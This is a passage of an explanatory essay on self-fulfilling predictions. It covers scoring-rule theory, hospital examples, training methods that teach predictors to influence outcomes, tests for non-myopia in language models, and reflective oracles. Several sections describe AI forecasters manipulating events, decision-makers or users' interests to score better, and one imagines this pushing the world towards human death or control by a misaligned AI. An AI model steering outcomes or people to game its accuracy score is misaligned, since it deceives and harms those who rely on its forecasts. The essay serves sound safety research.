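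Retraining leads to honest forecasts in the bank example, but not necessarily to a good outcome. Whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the initial forecasts. Retraining does not favour the run, whereas a forecaster that maximised its score would choose it. When several forecasts would each come true if made, choosing one also means choosing an outcome. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that predictions with this power give developers and regulators new responsibilities, and that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid them little attention.

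### Why honest forecasts rarely score best

No strictly proper scoring rule fixes the problem in every world. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule and every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a world in which that probability is the only fixed point but another forecast scores higher.

The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true. The forecaster can then choose any p and receive G(p), the expected score of an accurate forecast. For a strictly proper score, G is strictly convex (it curves upwards everywhere), so no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% can be better than all the others. Now suppose the world pulls the probability slightly towards 60%. The only fixed point is then 60%, but a more extreme forecast is almost accurate and still scores higher. For example, if a forecast of p leads to a probability of f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06, an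 honest forecast of 60% has an expected quadratic score of 0.52, while a forecast of 100% leads to a 96% chance and scores 0.92.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), a forum post that preceded the paper, explains the incentive with a betting market. A trader buys securities that pay $1 if a candidate wins an election, until the price reaches the trader's honest estimate. The trader now benefits if the candidate wins, so buying one more security at a small loss may be worthwhile if it makes a win more likely, because that raises the value of the securities already bought. Maximising a proper score is equivalent to trading in such a market, so a forecaster with influence over the outcome has the same reason to move its prediction past its honest estimate.

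For an event with two outcomes, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% has to satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p),

where f′ is the slope of the response, g is the slope of G and g′ is the slope of g. The left side is the forecast's error. For the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) is just p − ½, so the error is the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the coin example, that gives 0.2 × 33.3 = 6.7 points, which is indeed the difference between 83.3% and 76.7%.

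The error can be zero only if, at that point, a small change in the forecast would have no effect (f′ = 0) or G is flat (g = 0), as it is at 50% for the quadratic and log scores. Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point between 0% and 100%. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. It also doesn't give the size of the error, so the best-scoring forecast could still be wrong by a negligible amount.

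The same equation limits how large the error can be. If the slope of f never exceeds L in size, the error is at most L/2 for the quadratic score and about 0.22L for the log score. With L = 0.25, these limits are 12.5 and 5.5 percentage points. If L is below 1, the forecast's distance from the fixed point is at most these limits divided by 1 − L. That distance can be much larger than the error, because the forecast moves the outcome along with it. The limit on distance becomes useless as L approaches 1.

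### Two outcomes and more than two

With two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on L can choose a score that makes the error as small as they like. For example, if g(p) = e^(Kp), then g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K.

This is hardly practical. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point when L is 1, K has to be 100. A given small misreport then lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A human forecaster would need absurdly large stakes, and an AI trained on this score might learn almost nothing about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every score with such a guarantee has a version of this problem: the stakes differ between probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

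The exponential score also makes the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others. Its G rises with p, so among honest forecasts of a bank run, 90% scores highest. A designer could reverse the formula to favour 10%, but would have to know in advance which outcome was better.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small in every world with a given L. We can picture the possible forecasts for three outcomes as a triangle, with G as the height of a surface above it. Accurate forecasts on the same contour line of this surface earn the same score. The proof constructs a world where moving the forecast sideways along a contour shifts the real probabilities uphill. The sideways error lowers the score slightly, but the uphill shift raises it by more. This construction fails with two outcomes because the forecast can only move along a line, which leaves no sideways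 direction.

For small L, the unavoidable error in this proof is only about 0.013L, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. So the theorem rules out a perfect score for three outcomes but doesn't show that the best achievable score would be bad. It also concerns the worst case over all possible responses, so a designer who knew more about f might do better.

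### How large are the errors in simulations?

Oesterheld and colleagues first simulated forecasts with two outcomes, using straight-line responses with slopes between 0 and 1. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest errors matched the theoretical limits for both the quadratic and the log score, so a better proof could not lower them. At higher slopes the errors shrank again, because almost any forecast comes true when the slope is close to 1, and a forecast can't go beyond 0% or 100%.

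They then generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes and found the forecast with the best quadratic score in each. The search took too long in 52 cases, leaving 948. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and the median was 0.076. A distance of 0.10 could mean that the forecast gives one outcome 7 percentage points too much and another 7 too little. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.15 away from the fixed point.

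A stronger response tended to produce a larger error, but the correlation was only 0.31. The position of the fixed point mattered somewhat more, with larger errors when the honest forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances (r = 0.41), presumably because the forecaster then had more to gain by exaggerating.

The simulations show that substantial errors don't require a specially constructed world, but these averages aren't estimates for real forecasters. In the simulated worlds, each outcome announced with certainty produces its own random set of probabilities, unrelated to the others. Few published forecasts affect events that much.

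### The preference for predictable outcomes

A forecaster that maximises its score has a reason to make the world more predictable. Suppose that forecasting 70% would make an event 70% likely, and forecasting 90% would make it 90% likely. Under the quadratic score, a 70% forecast scores higher when the event happens than when it doesn't. Raising the true chance to 90% would therefore improve the expected score even if the forecast stayed at 70%, and changing the forecast to 90% would improve it further.

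The same argument applies to any score that treats the two outcomes symmetrically, so among honest forecasts the forecaster does best with the one furthest from 50%. An asymmetric score may favour one outcome instead. For example, if G(p) = p², the forecaster gains by making the event more likely even when this makes it less predictable, as when its chance rises from 10% to 50%.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes an extreme version of this worry. The most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or controlled by a misaligned AI, since people make the world much harder to predict. A forecaster that pushed the world in this direction would be acting like an agent with a goal, even though its developers had only asked for accurate forecasts. The danger would remain even if there were only one fixed point and it were safe, because the best-scoring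 forecast might not be a fixed point.

How serious this is depends on how much the forecaster can influence and whether it maximises its score. A single probability in a newspaper gives it little influence over the world, as the post acknowledges, but millions of connected predictions would give it much more. Predictable outcomes can be good or bad. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between a world in which banks never fail and one in which they always fail, because both are very predictable. The mathematics also assumes that the forecaster knows how people will respond and chooses its forecast accordingly. Whether ordinary training produces such a forecaster is a separate question.

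### Self-fulfilling forecasts in medicine

Self-fulfilling predictions can do harm without any such forecaster. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer terminally ill cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and stops giving radiotherapy to patients who are unlikely to. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the people it would have helped.

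Suppose the two groups are the same size, the hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, and six-month survival was 60% for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. Suppose also that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow tumours, but without it survival with fast ones falls to 20%. After the change, the model is better at telling survivors from non-survivors. The chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 71%. A hospital that monitored only this measure would conclude that the model was working well.

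Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal a problem, because the model predicts 40% and only 20% survive. If the hospital responded by retraining the model, the new model would predict 20%. Patients with fast tumours would still go untreated and 20% would survive, so the new forecast would be an accurate and stable fixed point, but a harmful one.

Real cases are harder to measure because nobody sees what would have happened after a different forecast. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang list loans, house prices and the severity of illness as areas where researchers have documented effects of predictions on outcomes. They explain that if a model always gives the same forecast to people with the same characteristics, researchers generally can't use the data to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the characteristics.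 Some randomness in the forecasts would solve this, but doctors can't randomize whether they tell a family that a patient has no hope.

This problem is severe in care after cardiac arrest. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and most deaths follow a decision to limit or withdraw life support because recovery seems unlikely. If the patient then dies, the death seems to confirm the forecast. It also enters the data doctors use to learn which signs predict death.

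Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. Of the 2,391 patients they studied at one centre, 1,431 had died after withdrawal of life support or from organ failure or another arrest. They included the patients who died from organ failure or another arrest because doctors may have limited their treatment too. Small panels drawn from 38 international experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

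In 913 cases (63.8%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 227 cases (15.9%) every expert on the panel did. At a threshold of 10%, these numbers fell to 203 and 18. The typical estimate was below 1%, but the study suggests that a minority of these patients had some real chance of living, and that counting every death as proof of a hopeless condition would bias the evidence. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and nobody can check their estimates against what would have happened.

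Patients whose life support continued provide a more direct test. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people in Germany who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors didn't withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Doctors had tested the eye reflexes of 29 of those 33 in the first week and found them absent in five, so a single bad sign could be misleading. But nobody with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

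This suggests that careful forecasts based on several signs mostly detect real brain damage and don't just bring about the deaths they predict. But the study was small and left out 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early. These patients' test results resembled those of patients who did badly, which makes a large self-fulfilling effect less likely, but Goetze and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule one out.

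## When would training teach a predictor to influence what it predicts?

Training teaches a predictor to influence events if the training process compares predictions after they have had their effects and keeps whichever turned out more accurate. Population-based selection, competition between products and reinforcement learning can all work this way. Ordinary gradient training doesn't, even when developers repeat it on data that the model has influenced. But a model might learn to reason about its influence from training text in which people reason about their own.

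### The Predict-O-Matic

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine to answer any question about the future. An intern points out that its answers will shape events once everyone consults it. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy and stocks will rise, but a prediction that they will fall would also come true. The engineer isn't worried, because the company only trains the machine to fit the data. But the story also compares the parts of a large network to traders in a prediction market. Parts gain influence when the predictions they support come true, and a trader can profit by making a bet come true.

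Training that selects only for accuracy doesn't distinguish between foreseeing an event and causing it, so a predictor could learn to influence what it predicts without anyone at the company intending it. Whether it learns this depends on how training assigns credit for a prediction.

### What the learning signal includes

Let f(p) again be the probability of an event after a forecast of p. If the penalty is the squared error, its average is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², and its slope is

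2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − f(p)) pulls the forecast towards the event's actual frequency. The term f′(p)(1 − 2p) is the change in the penalty due to the forecast's effect on the outcome. Training on both terms leads towards the best-scoring forecast, which usually isn't honest. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes leaves out the second term. This training treats each outcome as given, even if the forecast helped to cause it, so it can only settle on a forecast that matches the resulting frequency.

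Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. We can work out what different kinds of training would do:

| Training | Does the signal include the forecast's effect? | Forecast | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed historical data | No | 90% | 20% |
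| Small updates on new outcomes | No | Around 70% | 70% on average |
| Population-based selection | Yes, if each learner has its own patients | 70% | 90% |
| Competition between products | Yes, if each product has its own hospitals | 70% | 90% |
| Reinforcement learning on forecasts | Yes | 70% | 90% |

The first row assumes that nobody in the old records received extra care and that the model ignores its own effect. It forecasts 90%, the patients get the care, and most of them survive. The forecast is badly wrong, but it happens to do the most good. (In the radiotherapy example, a model trained on old records did harm.)

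With small updates, the forecast never settles. While it is at or below 70%, patients go without extra care and 90% of them die, so training raises it. Once it passes 70%, patients get the care and only 20% die, so training lowers it again. The downward steps are two and a half times as large as the upward ones, so the forecast is at or below 70% for about five patients in seven, who miss out on the care.

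The last three rows assume a thorough search for the forecast with the lowest average error. That is exactly 70%, the highest forecast at which patients still don't get the extra care. Its average squared error is 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a forecast just above 70%.

### Retraining on data the model has influenced

The forum post *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a predictor trained in a world it influences would learn to pick whichever self-fulfilling prediction is easiest to get right. In its example, Bob suspects a colleague, Alice, of plotting against him and asks an AI system what she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him.

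The post's author later concluded that the argument was wrong. Suppose the system predicts a denunciation 70% of the time and support 30% of the time, and both predictions always come true. The new data then contain the two outcomes in the same proportions, so retraining should leave the system's probabilities unchanged. The system may predict the details of support much better than those of a denunciation, but this only means that it has more to learn about denunciations.

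The proportions can still drift. If each round of retraining uses a limited sample, one of the two predictions will eventually disappear by chance. Retraining also favours predictions that come true more reliably. If a fifth of the predictions of support failed and ended in a denunciation, the share of support would fall from 30% to 24%, then to 19%, and so on. The author also expects simpler self-fulfilling predictions to get more weight, because networks learn simple patterns more easily. So the competing parts in Demski's story could gain by making their predictions come true, but under ordinary gradient training they wouldn't gain just by making the world easier to predict.

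### Selection among learners

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing the training method could make a learner start to influence its own data. They call an incentive hidden if a learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no randomness at the next step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its average squared error and removes the error on the other, so it lowers the total error over time if the other number's variance is above 0.25. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this.

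The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often learned to make the high prediction. No learner's own gradient rewarded this, but learners that happened to do it got easier data, scored well and were more likely to be copied.

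Their other test was a prisoner's dilemma against the learner's own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so a learner averages 0 points if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. The researchers trained each learner only on its current reward, so it should have defected, and without selection it nearly always did. With population-based training, learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent selection.

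This happened even when selection took place after every round and so couldn't have favoured learners for their results over several rounds. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation was responsible. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperators tend to have higher scores. The same correlation affected Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action from experience, even with no selection between learners. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly compared constant cooperation with constant defection. Training a model only on its immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore later effects.

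They tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next round easier, a competitor then gets the benefit. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without selection, although populations of ten with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. More accurate recommenders might change users more anyway, so they compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the recommenders trained with population-based training still changed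 users more, while at low accuracy they changed users less. Context swapping didn't work well here. The researchers had built these effects on users into the simulation, so the results are evidence about training methods rather than about real readers.

### Competition between products

Companies and their customers also select predictors. In the bank-run example, announcing that a run is certain scores better than any honest forecast. If each newspaper covered a different but similar bank, readers who compared track records would move to the paper that announced a certain run, even if nobody there had planned this.

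The result changes if all the papers cover the same bank, because the best record then goes to whichever paper forecasts the shared outcome most accurately. Treutlein and Hudson find something similar in a model of a prediction market. If each trader has little influence on the published forecast, the market settles close to a forecast that comes true. Competition is therefore most likely to reward manipulation when each product has its own audience, as a personal assistant does. Customers also care about price and convenience, so this pressure may be weak.

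Developers can apply a similar pressure without noticing. If they choose training settings by comparing total error on outcomes that the predictions have affected, they will tend to keep settings that produce influential predictors.

### Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs

If the reward in reinforcement learning comes after an output has had its effects, the reward reflects those effects. An answer to a mathematics problem can't change a fixed answer key, so training against the key gives no incentive to influence it. But Krueger and colleagues point out that when people rate the answers, a model can also get higher ratings by changing what people like.

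For a language model, these effects begin with the next token. A comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* illustrates this with documents that contain two symbols. After a 0 the second symbol is always 0, and after a 1 it is hard to predict. Suppose half the documents start with each symbol, and a 1 is followed by one of eight equally likely symbols. If a model in pretraining raised its probability for an initial 0 from 50% to 90%, its average loss on the first symbol would rise from 0.69 to 1.20 nats. Its loss on the second would stay at 1.04, because the documents wouldn't change. But if the model wrote the first symbol itself and received a reward for predicting what followed, it would learn to always write 0.

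Hudson tested what happens when the learning signal includes a forecast's effect. A small model forecast the results of eight possible actions, a simulated decision-maker used the forecasts to choose one, and Hudson let the gradient pass through that choice. The model became very accurate about the chosen actions because it steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When Hudson cut the gradient through the choice in a model that had already learned to steer, the manipulation decreased. This supports the distinction between the two terms, but Hudson built the incentive in, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training creates one.

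### What a model trained on the past might do after deployment

A model may learn to reason about self-influence from its training text and apply that reasoning to its own forecasts, even if it is never rewarded for doing so. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, describes several forms this could take. The model might assume a rough distribution over what future predictors will say, or follow the chain of predictions about predictions for only a few steps. Neither approach is necessarily dangerous, though it is unclear what forecasts would result. More worryingly, the model might search for a forecast that would make itself true. Some of these forecasts are ruled out because readers wouldn't knowingly carry out a plan that the model expects to end in disaster. But a bad future could still look good to readers, and people sometimes bring about an outcome that nobody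 wants. For example, if a trusted model forecasts a fall in share prices, each shareholder is better off selling, which pushes prices down.

Rubi and Johannes argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that training may have a milder result, favouring a model that honestly reports its estimated probabilities over one that reports whatever would maximise its expected score. The two give the same answers on historical data, but honest reporting is simpler, because the score-maximiser has to estimate the probabilities and then also work out what to report. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would each make itself accurate, the score-maximiser picks 80%, while the honest model has no preference.

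This seems a good argument against score-maximising, but it doesn't show that a model would be consequence-blind, meaning that it would choose predictions without considering their effects. Rubi and Johannes themselves think complete consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default. An honest model that anticipates readers' reactions still has to choose between 80% and 30%, and its choice may decide what happens. A language model could also imitate someone who manipulates markets. If it continues a stock promoter's newsletter, it may produce a forecast designed to raise the share price, even though its training rewarded only accurate imitation.

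### Belief in other predictors

John_Maxwell's follow-up to the dualism post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), argues that a predictor can make self-fulfilling forecasts without recognising itself, as long as it treats some predictor as always right.

Suppose predictor A holds this belief about predictor B and expects an important person to act on B's next forecast. A drafts a story about what will happen and revises it until it is plausible. If B's forecast turns out wrong in the story, A changes the forecast to match the ending. The person in the story then acts differently, so A has to change the ending too. The revisions stop when the forecast and the ending agree. B might be a rival system or A itself described from the outside.

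For example, suppose that a crash follows 95% of the time when B forecasts a crash, and calm follows 60% of the time when B forecasts calm. A initially assigns equal probability to the two forecasts. If A discards every story in which B is wrong, it keeps 95% of the crash stories and 60% of the calm ones, so the probability it assigns to B forecasting a crash rises to 61%. Assuming that B is right has made A favour the forecast that more reliably makes itself true. If A and B are the same machine, A's answer is the forecast that people act on.

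John_Maxwell conceded that this wouldn't always happen. Making the forecast fit the ending can make the ending less plausible, and making the ending more plausible can make the forecast fit it less well, so gradual revision may get stuck. But stories with a self-fulfilling forecast would still be among the most plausible, and a good search would tend to find them. A more basic problem is that B's track record may come from questions it couldn't influence. Such a record is weak evidence about questions where B's answer changes the outcome, and a predictor with a good model of B would take this into account.

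Repeated use could have a similar effect. If people keep asking the same question, and the predictor's input includes its last answer and how they reacted, its answers may change until one of them comes true. Two predictors that have no information about themselves could also reach such an answer together if each receives the other's forecasts.

### Testing language models

Krueger's tests are hard to run on a language model because they evaluate a training method, and a pretrained model is already trained. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a forum post, considers two ways round this. Researchers could explain the prisoner's dilemma in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. Or they could fine-tune the model on immediate rewards only and see whether it still cooperates with its future self. According to the post, such cooperation would be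 fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. However, the model might cooperate because people in its training data do, or because it recognises the test from the published paper. One suggestion in the discussion was to use an invented language so that imitation would help less.

*Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* found that fine-tuned models steered away from toxic text, which could mean that they chose tokens for their later effects. A commenter raised a similar objection, that an ordinary next-token predictor would do the same if the prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive. The predictor would avoid words that lead towards an insult because such an assistant probably wouldn't have used them.

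The choice between 80% and 30% may be easier to interpret. Researchers could describe many invented markets in which either forecast would be self-fulfilling, and mirrored versions in which the self-fulfilling forecasts are 20% and 70%. A model that chose for predictability would pick 80% in the original markets and 20% in the mirrored ones, while a model that imitated optimists would pick 80% and 70%.

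## Can a predictor form consistent beliefs about a world that contains it?

An idealised predictor can form consistent beliefs about a world that contains it, as long as the rest of the world depends on its predictions only through answers to yes-or-no questions and the borderline answers are random. The known constructions need more computation than any real machine can perform, so real predictors can at best approximate them.

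### An event that defies its forecast

Suppose a circuit controls a lamp and reads a predictor's forecast of the probability that the lamp will be on at noon. If the forecast is below 50%, the circuit turns the lamp on. Otherwise it leaves the lamp off. The actual probability therefore jumps from 100% to 0% when the forecast reaches 50%, similar to the jump in the drivers' response to the traffic forecast. No forecast can match the probability that results from it, even if the predictor has a perfect model of the circuit and unlimited computing power.

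*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) removes this kind of contradiction by limiting the information the circuit gets. The circuit gets only a yes-or-no answer to whether the chance is at least 50%, rather than the number itself, and turns the lamp on if the answer is no. The answer is always yes if the chance is above 50% and no if it is below. At exactly 50%, the answer is a coin flip, so the lamp is on half the time and a forecast of 50% is correct.

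The random answers don't have to be evenly split. If the circuit asks about 30% instead, the consistent forecast is 30%, and the answer is yes 70% of the time. A consistent forecast also exists when the circuit asks repeatedly. If it asks the original question ten times and leaves the lamp off only when all ten answers are yes, a forecast of 50% is still correct, but each answer now has about a 93% chance of being yes.

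### The grain of truth

A predictor also has to learn which world it is in. A Bayesian predictor starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each one a prior weight. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the next observation, and the predictor outputs the weighted average of these probabilities. After seeing the observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

As in the earlier example of inferring a document's author, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior weight w by at most −ln w. If the true world has a weight of 1/1000, the excess is at most 6.9 nats however long the sequence, so the predictions must become accurate. This guarantee requires the true world to have positive weight. Kalai and Lehrer named this condition the "grain of truth" in 1993, when they studied players learning to predict each other in repeated games.

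The original lamp circuit violates this condition. Suppose it reads the exact forecast and acts on it every minute. The predictor never gives the actual outcome more than 50%, so its loss grows by at least 0.69 nats a minute. A hypothesis that correctly described both the circuit and the predictor would assign probability 1 to every actual outcome and have zero loss. If that hypothesis had a weight of 1/1000, the predictor's total loss could never exceed 6.9 nats, but it passes that limit in the tenth minute. Any other positive weight eventually leads to the same contradiction, so the true world can't be among the hypotheses.

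### Why a universal predictor leaves itself out

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor whose hypotheses are all computer programs, including programs that use random bits. Every extra bit in a program's shortest description halves its weight. Computing the exact predictions requires knowing which programs will produce more output and which will run forever without producing any, and no program can determine this in general. The predictor is therefore not computable. Since its hypotheses are all programs, they generally don't include a world that reacts to its exact predictions.

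The problem arises in only some of the worlds that contain the predictor. A program can approximate from below the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to a whole sequence, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. Its hypotheses therefore include a world that only samples from it, as software samples text from a language model. The problem arises when something compares the predictions and acts on the result. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, does this when it uses such a predictor to plan, so a world with two AIXI agents lies outside the hypotheses of both.

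Adding the missing world to the set doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why with two players who each have a list of strategies the other might use. If player 2 adds player 1's actual strategy to the list, player 2's best strategy may change. The new strategy may be missing from player 1's list, and adding it may change player 1's strategy. Each list has to contain the other player's best strategy, which itself depends on that player's list.

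### How a reflective oracle works

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. The classic example, a halting oracle, determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop. But it can't in general predict programs that consult a halting oracle themselves, so the same problem recurs for those programs.

Fallenstein and colleagues' oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with at least a given probability p. A program can even query the oracle about itself. As with the lamp, the answer is certain if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below p, and may be random if it equals p.

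To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a table that lists the probability of a yes to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. The answers have to fit the programs' behaviour, which itself depends on the answers. When a program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer yes with any probability, which fills in the jump that made the lamp unpredictable. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one table satisfies all the conditions.

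With this oracle, a program can estimate another program's probabilities by asking questions that each halve the remaining range, so ten questions narrow a probability down to about a tenth of a percentage point. This works even if the other program is predicting the first. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two ordinary programs that tried to simulate each other would run forever. With the oracle, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that such players always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

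They left the universal predictor to later work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes a solution that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein began in 2016. It constructs a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies of Bayesian players whose hypotheses come from that same set. This satisfies the grain of truth condition for a very broad class of games.

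This solution is far from realistic. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answers, but without ever indicating how close they are. More than one oracle can also be consistent. For example, suppose a program uses its oracle to check whether its own probability of outputting 1 is at least 50%, and outputs 1 if it is. Probabilities of 0%, 50% and 100% are all consistent, so the program's behavior depends on which oracle it has. The earlier bank example has the same problem, because several forecasts of a run would each have come true.

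All the predictors must also share one oracle, which already determines how their predictions fit together. Meulemans and colleagues describe the result as a kind of "precomputed consistency". Real predictors would have to work out much of this for themselves.

### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. Self-AIXI, a variant that Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, does predict its own actions, but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. A more direct approach uses Solomonoff's predictor for the entire history of actions and observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the agent that plans with this predictor joint AIXI.

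Joint AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses, because its planning makes it harder to compute than any of them. As a result, Wyeth and Hutter show, its predictor can fail even in a trivial environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never converges to near-certainty that the next observation will match the action, and the combined probability it gives to all the correct observations falls to zero. AIXI's usual predictor, which takes the actions as given, doesn't have this problem.

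Some of the predictor's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that rescaling them to add up to one lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, including this one. The original failure must therefore come from the probability it keeps reserving for the sequence to end, not from coming to expect the wrong observation. No one yet knows whether rescaling also works when the environment is random.

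The proof of failure also uses actions chosen to defeat the predictor. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions, so the result shows that a guarantee is missing, not that the agent would fail in practice. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles resolve these problems neatly, but point out that the resulting agents still have unlimited computing power. It is therefore unclear how such agents would treat improvements to their own reasoning.

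Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with a reflective oracle. Each hypothesis is a complete "universe" containing both the agent and its environment, and the agent updates its beliefs on both its actions and its observations. They prove that universes containing such agents remain among the hypotheses, so the agents' predictions of themselves and each other become accurate over time. This also solves a problem that Catt and colleagues left open, which was how to ensure that an agent like Self-AIXI is among its own hypotheses.

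They also construct an alternative oracle that answers questions about the universal predictor's own predictions. It handles programs that never stop in a more natural way than a reflective oracle, which divides their missing probability arbitrarily between the possible outputs. But with the alternative, every agent has to use the same prior and can consult the oracle only a limited number of times before each action, so agents can't plan exactly over an unlimited future.

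The convergence result covers only what actually happens. An agent that wrongly believes any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster may never make a change, and so never find out that it was wrong. Predicting its own actions can make this worse, because the agent may also treat an unusual action as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

### Similar agents as evidence about each other

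A predictor that prefers simple hypotheses can treat one agent's behaviour as evidence about other agents. Suppose describing one agent's program takes 100 bits. Describing two unrelated agents of this size takes 200 bits, but describing two copies might take only 110, because the second description can refer back to the first. A universe with two copies then starts with 2⁹⁰ times the weight of any particular universe with two unrelated agents. There are far more ways to choose an unrelated agent, which offsets much of this advantage, but copies still get much more weight than they would if the agents were independent.

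Meulemans and colleagues prove that under Solomonoff's prior, beliefs about the agent and its environment are never fully independent, whichever programming language defines the description lengths. For some pairs of agent and environment, the dependence is arbitrarily strong. The theorem doesn't establish how strong it is for a typical pair, and they point out that dependent beliefs sometimes lead to exactly the same predictions as independent ones.

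The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how this could affect decisions. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let c be the probability that the other player is an exact copy, and q the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about a copy's choice, its expected scores are

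cooperate: 2c + 2(1 − c)q

defect: 1 + 2(1 − c)q.

It should therefore cooperate if c is above ½, whatever q is.

Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated version in which two identical agents care only about the current round and don't know that they are copies. Their moves always match, and each match makes them more confident that they are copies. Suppose they initially assign this a 10% probability. They defect at first, and switch to cooperation once fewer than one in nine unrelated players (by prior weight) would have defected in every round so far. They eventually reach this point if 5% of unrelated players would keep defecting forever, but if 20% would, the two copies never cooperate. Cooperation therefore depends on the prior as well as on the agents being identical.

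In the game with the prize and the frog, treating one's own choice as evidence was a mistake because the model's hypotheses included only informed experts. Here the hypotheses include the agent itself, and the program it shares with its copy determines both choices. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, still recommends defecting because neither player's choice changes the other's. Its supporters could accept the same predictions about what the copy will do, so they disagree with Meulemans and colleagues only about how to choose.

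### Predictors with limited computing power

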